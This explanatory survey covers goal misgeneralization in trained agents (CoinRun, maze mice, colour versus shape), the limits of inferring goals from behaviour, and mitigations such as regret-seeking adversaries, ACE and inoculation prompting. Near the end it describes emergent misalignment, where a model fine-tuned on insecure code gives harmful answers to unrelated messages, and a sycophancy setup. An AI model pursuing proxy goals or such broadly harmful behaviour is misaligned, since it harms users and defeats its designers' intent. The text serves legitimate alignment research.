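The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Both had the same levels, reward and image-processing layers, so a single ranking of goals by simplicity would predict that they learn the same goal. They may have differed because an actor can do well by pressing "right" almost everywhere, but a critic has to distinguish the end of a level from the middle, and the wall is a good sign of the end. If so, which proxy is simpler depends on the output a component has to produce as well as on its input.

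### Colour, shape and luck

The remaining task removed location as a possible proxy by placing the goal at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding attempts where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. This looks like a clear preference for colour over shape.

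Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where the preference comes from. They noticed that in the original test, the game shrinks each image from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish in about half of them, but the gem in only about a fifth. An agent can't choose a line it can't see, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about colour and shape.

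They then built a simpler version, with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and shapes that stay recognisable after the shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and, here, its training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves, so they could easily tell whether an agent was still competent. An agent heading for one object also stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

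Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, even though they had received the same training. The agents usually showed no loss of competence.

The explanation they propose starts from how the agent receives colours. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, with no blue. On a plain black background, the objects look like this:

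| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line from either grid. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the line it trained on. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes for the gem. The two agents differ only in which grid they use, but an observer would say that the first cares about shape and the second about colour.

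To check this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves room for other causes. In another experiment, 100 agents trained on a red line, which appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical in that grid, yet about half the agents chose a red gem over a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

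Of the 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

These results limit the claim that simplicity reliably selects a particular proxy. For a yellow object on a black background, the red and green grids are mirror images, so any measure of simplicity that treats the grids alike must rank "find it in red" and "find it in green" as equally simple. Simplicity could explain why an agent uses one grid rather than combining both with the object's shape, but not which grid it uses, which the seed seems to determine. Langosco and colleagues, however, found the same behaviour across several seeds in each of their tasks. Simplicity may therefore reliably predict the learned goal when one goal is much easier to learn than its rivals, but when the rivals are close, forecasters should expect different seeds to give different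 goals. In that case, a test of a single agent shows a goal that its training can produce, which may not be the usual one.

### Later results on shape and training order

Newer experiments have confirmed that ordinary training can produce agents with proxy goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found goal misgeneralization in small grid games when they trained agents on randomly generated levels, which is the standard method. Newer experiments have given less support to the claim that agents prefer colour.

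In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the agents move through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a fixed colour and shape. The researchers tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. The agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour, the opposite of the original result with the gem.

The researchers also fitted a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It assigns each feature a strength, which determines how much the agent comes to value that feature when training rewards it. The strengths for the features used in training goals were:

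| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than every colour, but red is stronger than the diamond. So the agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black may be weak because the maze walls are also black. Whether colour or shape is simpler for a network seems to depend on the particular shapes, how the game draws them and what else is in the picture.

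The strengths come from the agents' own choices, so they might only redescribe those choices. To test this, the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained on two goals in succession. Its error was about half that of a guess that treats every outcome as equally likely. The model can therefore predict preferences it was not fitted to, although it first needs data from similar agents.

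The agents trained in two stages also provide evidence on whether the order of training matters. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. One that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross never came to value crosses much. It already valued red, which was enough to find the new goal. But the effect of order is small overall, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted nearly as well as the full one. A version that used only the last stage did much worse.

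Each training history had only one seed, which is a serious limitation given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Averaging over many histories partly makes up for this, but the results for individual agents could be due to luck.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

A test can only separate goals that call for different behaviour in the test levels. By moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues learned that the agent was not simply seeking it. They couldn't tell whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall, because the wall was still at the right-hand end. After making the wall permeable, they could conclude that the actor was moving right. But the agent always starts at the far left, so it might equally be getting as far as possible from its starting point. Testing that would require levels where the agent starts elsewhere, and the results would still fit other possible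 goals.

One can also doubt whether an agent has a goal at all. *Understanding Goal Generalisation* tested whether an agent's choices fit a single ranking of objects. It gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had not been trained to choose between rewarding objects. The consistency is a good reason to speak of preferences, but a ranking of objects does not show what the agent would pursue in other kinds of levels.

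Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) present a more general method in *Agents and Devices*. They build on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. A *device* is a system described by its output for each input, while an *agent* is one described by what it optimises. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each description, given only the system's behaviour.

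Langosco and colleagues use this for a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Let τ be a recorded run through a level. For each possible reward function R, let p(τ | R) be the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce that run, and let η(R) be the prior probability of R. Then

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

with the sum taken over all the reward functions considered. A similar sum over devices gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the test levels but p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

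They tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid, using runs they constructed themselves. In one set, the runs always headed for the place where the goal had been in training. In another, the runs wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised path. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that the first set came from an agent and 0.07 that the second did, so it correctly separated a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

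The same method can say which goal an agent probably has. After we see τ, the probability of R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). If two goals make the observed runs equally probable, the first factor is the same for both and cancels out:

probability of R₁ / probability of R₂ = η(R₁) / η(R₂)

If several goals are still tied after testing, the choice between them therefore depends only on the prior. Langosco and colleagues gave the same prior probability to each goal on their list, which had one goal for every accessible square and one for the true goal, wherever it was. They excluded goals like "reach this square, except in mazes larger than any tested so far" in advance, as anyone would, but the agent's behaviour did not rule them out. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

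### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a prior favouring simple goals fails to identify an agent's goal if the agent might make mistakes. They discuss programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent that may be bad at getting what it wants.

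Armstrong and Mindermann's framework splits an agent into a reward function R, which gives its goals, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. They assume that the observer already knows π for every possible situation, so further tests can't help.

Their first theorem says that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that follows π whatever the reward is. The CoinRun agent might therefore want the coin but be very bad at looking for it anywhere except the right-hand end. It might even want to avoid coins. Behaviour can't rule out either possibility without some assumption about how well the agent plans.

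Most such pairs look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple pairs to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the agent. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so a program for π is at most slightly longer.
2. With a few more lines, we can turn π into a planner that always follows π, and pair it with a reward of zero for everything. This agent wants nothing.
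3. Or we can define a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and pair it with a planner that always takes the move with the highest immediate reward. This agent wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner in step 3 gives an agent that wants the opposite of everything it does and always fails.

All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible pair in complexity. The reversal in step 4 also works for any other pair. If someone's behaviour fits a sensible account of their goals and errors, it also fits an account of about the same length in which every goal has the opposite sign.

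The constant depends on the programming language, as it did for plus and quus. In a language with a single symbol for the correct pair, that pair would be much simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra lines are short, and admit that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

### A mouse in the dark

For example, suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and a light that is either on or off. The mouse goes to the cheese when the light is on and always goes right when it is off, so we know everything it would ever do.

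Suppose a toy language has a word for each thing we need, and every word or sign counts as one symbol. "Cheese" means the move towards the cheese. The mouse's policy is "if dark then right else cheese", which has 6 symbols. We write a reward by naming the move that earns a point, and a minus sign turns the point into a penalty. The planner "best" takes the move with the highest reward, and "worst" takes the move with the lowest.

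| What the mouse is like | Planner | Reward | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, goes wrong in the dark | if dark then right else best | cheese | 7 |
| Wants to do just what it does | best | if dark then right else cheese | 7 |
| Wants nothing | if dark then right else cheese | 0 | 7 |
| Wants to avoid cheese, usually fails | if dark then right else worst | − cheese | 8 |
| Wants the opposite of what it does | worst | − (if dark then right else cheese) | 8 |

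All five pairs produce the same behaviour in all four situations. The first three are the same length, but most people would choose the first.

The choice between these accounts matters to someone who wants to help the mouse. Suppose the light is off and the cheese is on the left. If the first account is right, we should carry the mouse to the left, because it is about to make a mistake. If the second is right, we should let it go right. If the third is right, it makes no difference what we do. If the fourth is right, going right is best because it keeps the mouse away from the cheese.

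Armstrong and Mindermann also considered changing the measure of simplicity. If it includes running time, the planner-reward pair with zero reward still does well, because running it takes hardly longer than running the policy. The same result for the other degenerate pairs requires assuming that the planner can read the reward's program. Limiting only the complexity of the reward doesn't help, since a reward of zero is the simplest possible. Limiting only the complexity of the planner favours a planner that never makes a mistake.

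### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest pair, but a small difference in length can matter a great deal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the degenerate ones were ten bits longer, it would be about a thousand times as probable as each of them. The conclusion that simplicity leads to the wrong pair therefore also requires the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give arguments but no proof.

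One argument is that human biases take a lot of space to describe. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the bias would have to include its strength in each case. Another argument is that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as irrational, so choosing one account requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. A third is that many people have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one.

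The point about disagreement is the strongest. The length of a full account of someone's biases matters less, because the policy also has to reproduce the effects of those biases, so every pair that fits it will be long. If a brain really produces behaviour by pursuing goals and making certain errors, describing those goals and errors might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. In the mouse's case, the sensible account was as short as the others but no shorter, and nothing guarantees that it will be the shortest for more complicated agents.

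People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that these judgments must rest on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. One such assumption in the agents-and-devices calculation is that an agent takes the best move for its goal with some fixed probability and otherwise moves at random. This assumption, which the calculation doesn't test, rules out an agent that systematically does the opposite of what it wants.

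### Looking inside the agent

The theorem applies to observers who see only behaviour, so information about how an agent works may help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may make the same move because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure and saw that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, we would say that she wants the money. But we would be assuming that the labels in the procedure mean what they seem to mean, and a brain or a trained network has no labels.

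Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this kind for CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They reproduced the failure with randomly placed coins and let the agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. The agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin was during training, and rarely when it met the coin.

On the test levels, they then trained two programs to decide when the agent should get help. One received the game's image and called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If they are right, it is hard to argue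 that the agent wants the coin but looks in the wrong place. This evidence is indirect, though. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, so the second program may have done well enough by detecting ledges, without learning about coins.

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, by contrast, does track its cheese. During training the cheese moved around within a region, so its position was useful for reaching it, whereas the CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always in the same place. To check that the 11 cheese-tracking channels affect behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It still changed the move in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels seem to carry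 some other information too.

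## Changing which goal training selects

Designers who find that their agent has learned a proxy can change the levels it trains on, the signal it learns from, or the learner's bias. Each method requires someone to supply information that the original training left out, but the kind of information differs greatly between methods.

The most direct change is to add levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to help, but Langosco and colleagues already knew that the coin was the thing to move. Designers who haven't thought of the proxy don't know which levels to add, and a random sample of levels may contain too few that separate the two goals.

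### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the search to a program. A policy that chases a proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, because it earns much less there than the best policy would. A program that looks for high regret can therefore find those levels without anyone naming the proxy. This program, the *adversary*, keeps choosing levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent keeps learning to do better in them. Ideally, training ends with a policy that achieves *minimax expected regret*:

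min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here G is the expected regret of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ. The adversary chooses Λ to maximize G, and training adjusts π to minimize that maximum.

Their Theorem 2 says that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels deployment brings. The proof is short:

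1. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment is at most the worst-case regret.
2. Some policy has no regret anywhere, namely the one that plays optimally in every level. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, and so a regret of at most ε in deployment.

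Step 2 requires that the agent can observe which level it is in. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

In the earlier example with 1,000 levels and a tolerance of 0.02, a proxy-seeker could earn nothing in ten distinguishing levels and still pass, because its average loss was 0.01. An adversary can put all the weight on those ten levels, which raises the loss to 1, fifty times the tolerance. The same test excludes the policy that fetches the coin in 980 levels and stands still in the other 20. An ideal adversary therefore makes the learner's bias irrelevant to how well the agent does in any level the adversary can choose.

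The adversary needs to choose levels where the agent's regret is high, not just levels where its score is low. An adversary that minimised the agent's return would choose impossible levels, such as mazes with the cheese walled off, where every policy scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with this kind of adversary, the agents did not become competent in any kind of level.

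The theorem covers only the levels the adversary can choose, so if every maze in the set is 13 by 13, it does not cover larger mazes. The reward must also be correct in every level the adversary finds, however strange. An adversary that looks for extreme cases may well find the ones the designers forgot when they wrote the reward function.

### How well the adversaries worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with training under two adversaries. The first stores 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and has the agent replay them. The second, ACCEL, also edits stored levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, neither could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying supply from one in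 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested a supply with none.

In the task where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training produced mice that sought the corner unless at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. With either adversary, 1% was enough to prevent this, and some versions needed less. ACCEL did best when the researchers computed the exact regret for it, preventing goal misgeneralization in all three of their tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

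The second task has both a dish and cheese, which are together in most training levels. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. To encourage this goal, the researchers showed the mouse the dish in six identical layers of its input and the cheese in only one. This makes the dish more available, in the sense Hermann and colleagues use for image features. Even so, ordinary training produced cheese-seekers once the dish and cheese were apart in about 1% of levels. One possible reason is that touching the dish ends the attempt, so a dish-seeker cannot find the cheese afterwards, whereas a mouse that reaches the corner can still wander.

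The adversaries failed in several ways:

- With no distinguishing levels in the supply, neither adversary had anything to find. ACCEL succeeded even then if the researchers let its edits move the cheese, but somebody had to write an edit that moves cheese.
- In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did worse than random levels when it had to estimate regret from the highest return so far. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the highest return stays low and the level looks as if it has little left to teach.
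- Some agents had blind spots. The researchers tested single agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and some missed the cheese in particular places although they found it in most others.

From the start, the reward function had given a point for touching the cheese, so it already distinguished the intended goal from reaching the corner. But the cheese was always in the corner in the original levels, so both goals earned the same reward. The designers don't have to think of the corner as a possible goal, but they do have to supply a reward that is correct wherever the cheese might be and a set of levels in which its position can vary. If they have only a record of past successes with the cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot be used to determine whether success meant reaching the cheese or reaching the corner.

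### Keeping two goals and asking which

Designers can have the learner produce several goals that fit the training and choose among them afterwards, instead of eliminating the proxy during training. They then don't have to rely on the simplest one. Two runs of ordinary training may both find the same shortcut, so the method has to make the solutions differ.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes two ways to train classifiers to find different solutions that fit the same labelled data. Teney and others trained a collection of networks with a penalty for relying on the same features. Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, and uses some extra examples without labels. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but the method penalizes them if one head's answers on the extra examples help to predict another's.

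In the training collages, each image has a zero with a car or a one with a truck. If the extra examples include a zero with a truck, one head can classify by the digit and the other by the vehicle, and a person can find out which head is right by labeling that one collage. But if all the extra examples pair digits and vehicles the same way as the training collages, DivDis has no disagreement to reward, and both heads may use the digit.

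Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, and several colleagues applied the idea to agents. Their algorithm, ACE, first learns from ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording the first 50 steps of each but receiving no reward. It uses these recordings and the original rewards to construct two candidate reward functions, which turn out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

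The "prudent" version of the agent pursues the average of the two. Alternatively, a person looks at two pictures, one of a situation that each candidate rates highly, and picks the right one. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps with the chosen reward function. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
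| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had jumped over, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because only the ACE agent had practised on levels with randomly placed coins, and that practice alone could explain some of the improvement. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the success rate doesn't show how many of those misses came from a lack of skill.

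Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that the person supplies a single bit of information. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, but choosing among a thousand takes ten, and the skeptic's list of candidates is infinite. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before anyone looked at the pictures. "Get the coin, except in levels with exactly seven obstacles" wasn't one of the options, presumably because of some preference built into the algorithm. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine that preference. The method needs both a person who knows the intended goal and a bias good enough to put that goal on a very short list.

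The prudent agent doesn't need the person, but averaging works only when the goals are compatible. For example, an agent can often collect a coin on its way to the right-hand end. But if a mouse has time to reach only one of two places, the cheese on its left or the corner on its right, and each earns one point under its own goal, then both options average half a point and the mouse has no reason to prefer the cheese.

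### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to do some of the analysis that designers would otherwise do. They trained an agent in the maze where the cheese is somewhere in a region around the top-right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 descriptions of 300 runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese apart from its location.

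The researchers then recorded 158 runs with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of them. It chose the run shown second in 56% of pairs, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original levels.

The new reward improved the mouse's performance with randomly placed cheese for seven sizes of the training region and made no difference for three. It helped most at size 4. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, it didn't help at all, because a new reward for getting cheese can't break an exact tie without new levels. (Nait El Barj and Sautory describe one agent trained with each reward, so luck may explain some of the differences between sizes.)

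GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but its judgments of whether a given path reached the cheese were correct 77% of the time. This is encouraging for supervising agents at tasks that the supervisor can't do. The researchers' instructions stated that the goal was to get to the cheese, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 worked out the intended goal. GPT-4 added a list of things that might change, including the size of the maze, moving walls and fake cheeses. The researchers chose to vary the cheese's location.

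### Asking an expert

An agent can also keep its proxy goal and ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move. With each measure, the agent got more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely.

Asking at random moments, however, worked significantly better than any of the five, and about as well as a program that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation. An agent that asks at random gets some help early in the level, when the expert can still guide it to the coin, rather than mostly at the right-hand wall. An agent with a proxy goal may be confident about what to do next, so its uncertainty is a poor signal that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

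Trinh and colleagues trained the expert, another network, on the test levels and rewarded it for getting randomly placed coins. That training supplied the intended goal. An agent that asks for help gets the expert's guidance one move at a time, but someone must still have decided which goal the expert should pursue.

An agent that has to ask for help forever isn't much use, so it also needs to generalise from the help it gets. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that never sees its rewards and learns only from a mentor, aiming for its rate of asking to fall towards zero. The analysis assumes *local generalization*, that is, that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as good as doing what the mentor would do now. The nearest-neighbour method relies on the same assumption. But the mentor might run right on one CoinRun screen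 and turn back on another that differs only in a few yellow pixels. The two screens are very similar when compared pixel by pixel, so copying the mentor's move from one to the other would fail. The agent therefore still needs a suitable notion of similarity to generalise from the mentor's moves.

### Describing the goal, or the proxy, in words

Designers might tell the agent what they want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a 2023 master's thesis in which Giulio Starace tried to shift an agent's inductive bias by describing its task to it in ordinary language.

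If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that is told "get the coin" and runs right still earns full reward. Both goals earn the same reward, so the agent could learn to treat those words as an instruction to run right. The description can help only if the network already connects the word "coin" with coins, for instance because it has trained on a large amount of text. Designers who state the goal in a sentence are relying on that earlier training to have given the sentence its usual meaning.

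In *inoculation prompting*, designers fine-tune a language model (train it further on new examples) with an added instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with short maths problems whose answers are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in all capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never in all capitals.

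The training answers were identical in both cases, and every answer was consistent with both habits. The researchers controlled which habit carried over by choosing which one to mention.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the model expects a Spanish answer, so there is little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general. It does not expect the capital letters, so it still has to learn to use them. Marty and colleagues give a similar account of classifiers, in which a feature is worth learning only if it saves enough bits on the labels. In the Spanish example, the instruction already saves the bits that a habit of speaking Spanish would save.

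To test whether the instruction's meaning matters, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. An instruction's effect therefore depends more on what the model has learned to associate with the words than on the words themselves.

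Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the technique independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of their four tests, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 using data with a shortcut feature, in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores, so ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy. The best inoculation instruction, which stated that reviews with the ambiance label score higher, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

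In another test, a model learned from conversations in which a user proposed an answer to a maths problem and the answer was always right. The goals "agree with the user" and "agree if the user is right" fit these conversations equally well. Most instructions telling the model that the user was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later, though the effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

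Wichers and colleagues also tested whether instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour before training suppress it better afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases, which supports the explanation based on surprise. In a fifth case, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour beforehand, yet some still suppressed it afterwards. That fits the explanation less well, unless the model learned to follow the instruction during the same training.

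Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Early experiments also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, and Tan and colleagues found that some instructions could still bring back a suppressed trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses co-occurring traits more strongly when the model is trained to predict the instruction and the user's message as well as the answer.

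The main limitation of inoculation is that someone has to know the unwanted behaviour before training, because nobody can write an instruction describing a proxy they have not thought of. But inoculation does not need new examples of the intended behaviour. The adversary of Abdel Sadek and colleagues works without a description of the proxy, though it requires a correct reward for the intended goal.

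### Making the unwanted solution more complex

Unlike these methods, the one in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) acts directly on the measure of simplicity. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the idealised learner favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC depends on the training data, so designers could look for data that makes the unwanted solution more complex without making it less accurate.

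One experiment trained networks to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The string (()()) is correctly nested, and ))(( is not, although it has as many opening as closing brackets. The training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of each bracket, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The two methods give different answers only on the missing strings, and tests on those showed that most networks counted.

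Wang and Murfet then measured each training string's *susceptibility* for each solution, which tells how much the solution's LLC rises when that string gets slightly more weight. To favour nesting, one should add strings that make counting more complex and leave nesting alone. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in a string's weight is proportional to

(susceptibility for counting) − (susceptibility for nesting)

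Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding some strings raises the LLC of counting by 0.3 and the LLC of nesting by 0.1. After 10,000 examples, the difference of 0.2 multiplies the idealised learner's odds in favour of nesting by 10,000^0.2, or about six.

Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings also have two brackets too many of one kind, but their closing brackets tend to come too early, as in `)))(()`. Both rules reject both types, so adding more of these strings to the training data leaves the rules fitting it equally well. Wang and Murfet generated more of each type and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. The table shows accuracy on the strings missing from training, where a network that checks nesting scores near 1 and a network that counts brackets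 scores near 0.

| Training data | LLC of counting | LLC of nesting | Mean accuracy on missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Hardly changes | Rises | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Falls | Falls much more | 0.497 |

When the training data included more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is strong evidence that data can change which solution training selects even when both solutions are equally accurate on that data. The result also supports using the LLC to predict the outcome of ordinary training.

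Steering towards nesting was harder, and many networks still learned to count. The almost-equal strings were meant to make counting more complex. Instead, they made both solutions simpler, but they simplified nesting more, so the change was still in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

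To find the strings, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks, and they already knew how accurate each network was on the missing strings. They had therefore written down both rules, decided which answers counted as correct on strings like ))((, and trained networks that followed each rule. Someone with that much information could usually add the missing strings to the training data instead. Patterning might be more useful where designers can recognise the right behaviour in a finished network but can't reward it during training.

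## Forecasting the goals of large language models from simplicity

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes started from random parameters, so they had to learn what a coin or a piece of cheese looks like before they could pursue one. A large language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing. By the end, it can recognise and describe most things that people write about. Developers then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to turn it into an assistant. If those examples fit several goals, the model can learn any of them mostly by connecting something it already represents to its behaviour.

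Pretraining changes which goals are simple. The goal "answer as a careful doctor would" would take a very long program to specify, but a model pretrained on text by thousands of careful doctors may need only a few examples to learn it.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) includes a test that illustrates this. Models are fine-tuned on lines of code containing a function with a meaningless name, then asked what the function is. In one example, the code adds 17 to the function's value at −46 and prints −40. The value must be −57, which fits "subtract 11" and infinitely many other functions. According to the paper, a model succeeds at such tests by settling on a function it already represents.

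### Bad advice on one topic

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", which is called *emergent misalignment*. The examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be a harmful assistant", and the model often acted on the broad one. In later work on what they called weird generalization, Betley and colleagues found other cases where training a narrow habit changed a model's behaviour more broadly.

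Models trained on insecure code sometimes gave incoherent answers, so other researchers wrote new training sets of bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used two of these sets to measure how much training on bad advice about one topic affects answers about others. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice. Another language model then judged how many of the models' answers were unsafe, on the training topic and on others such as cooking and home repairs.

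They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and several other settings. For each pair of topics, the results from all five models fell close to a single line:

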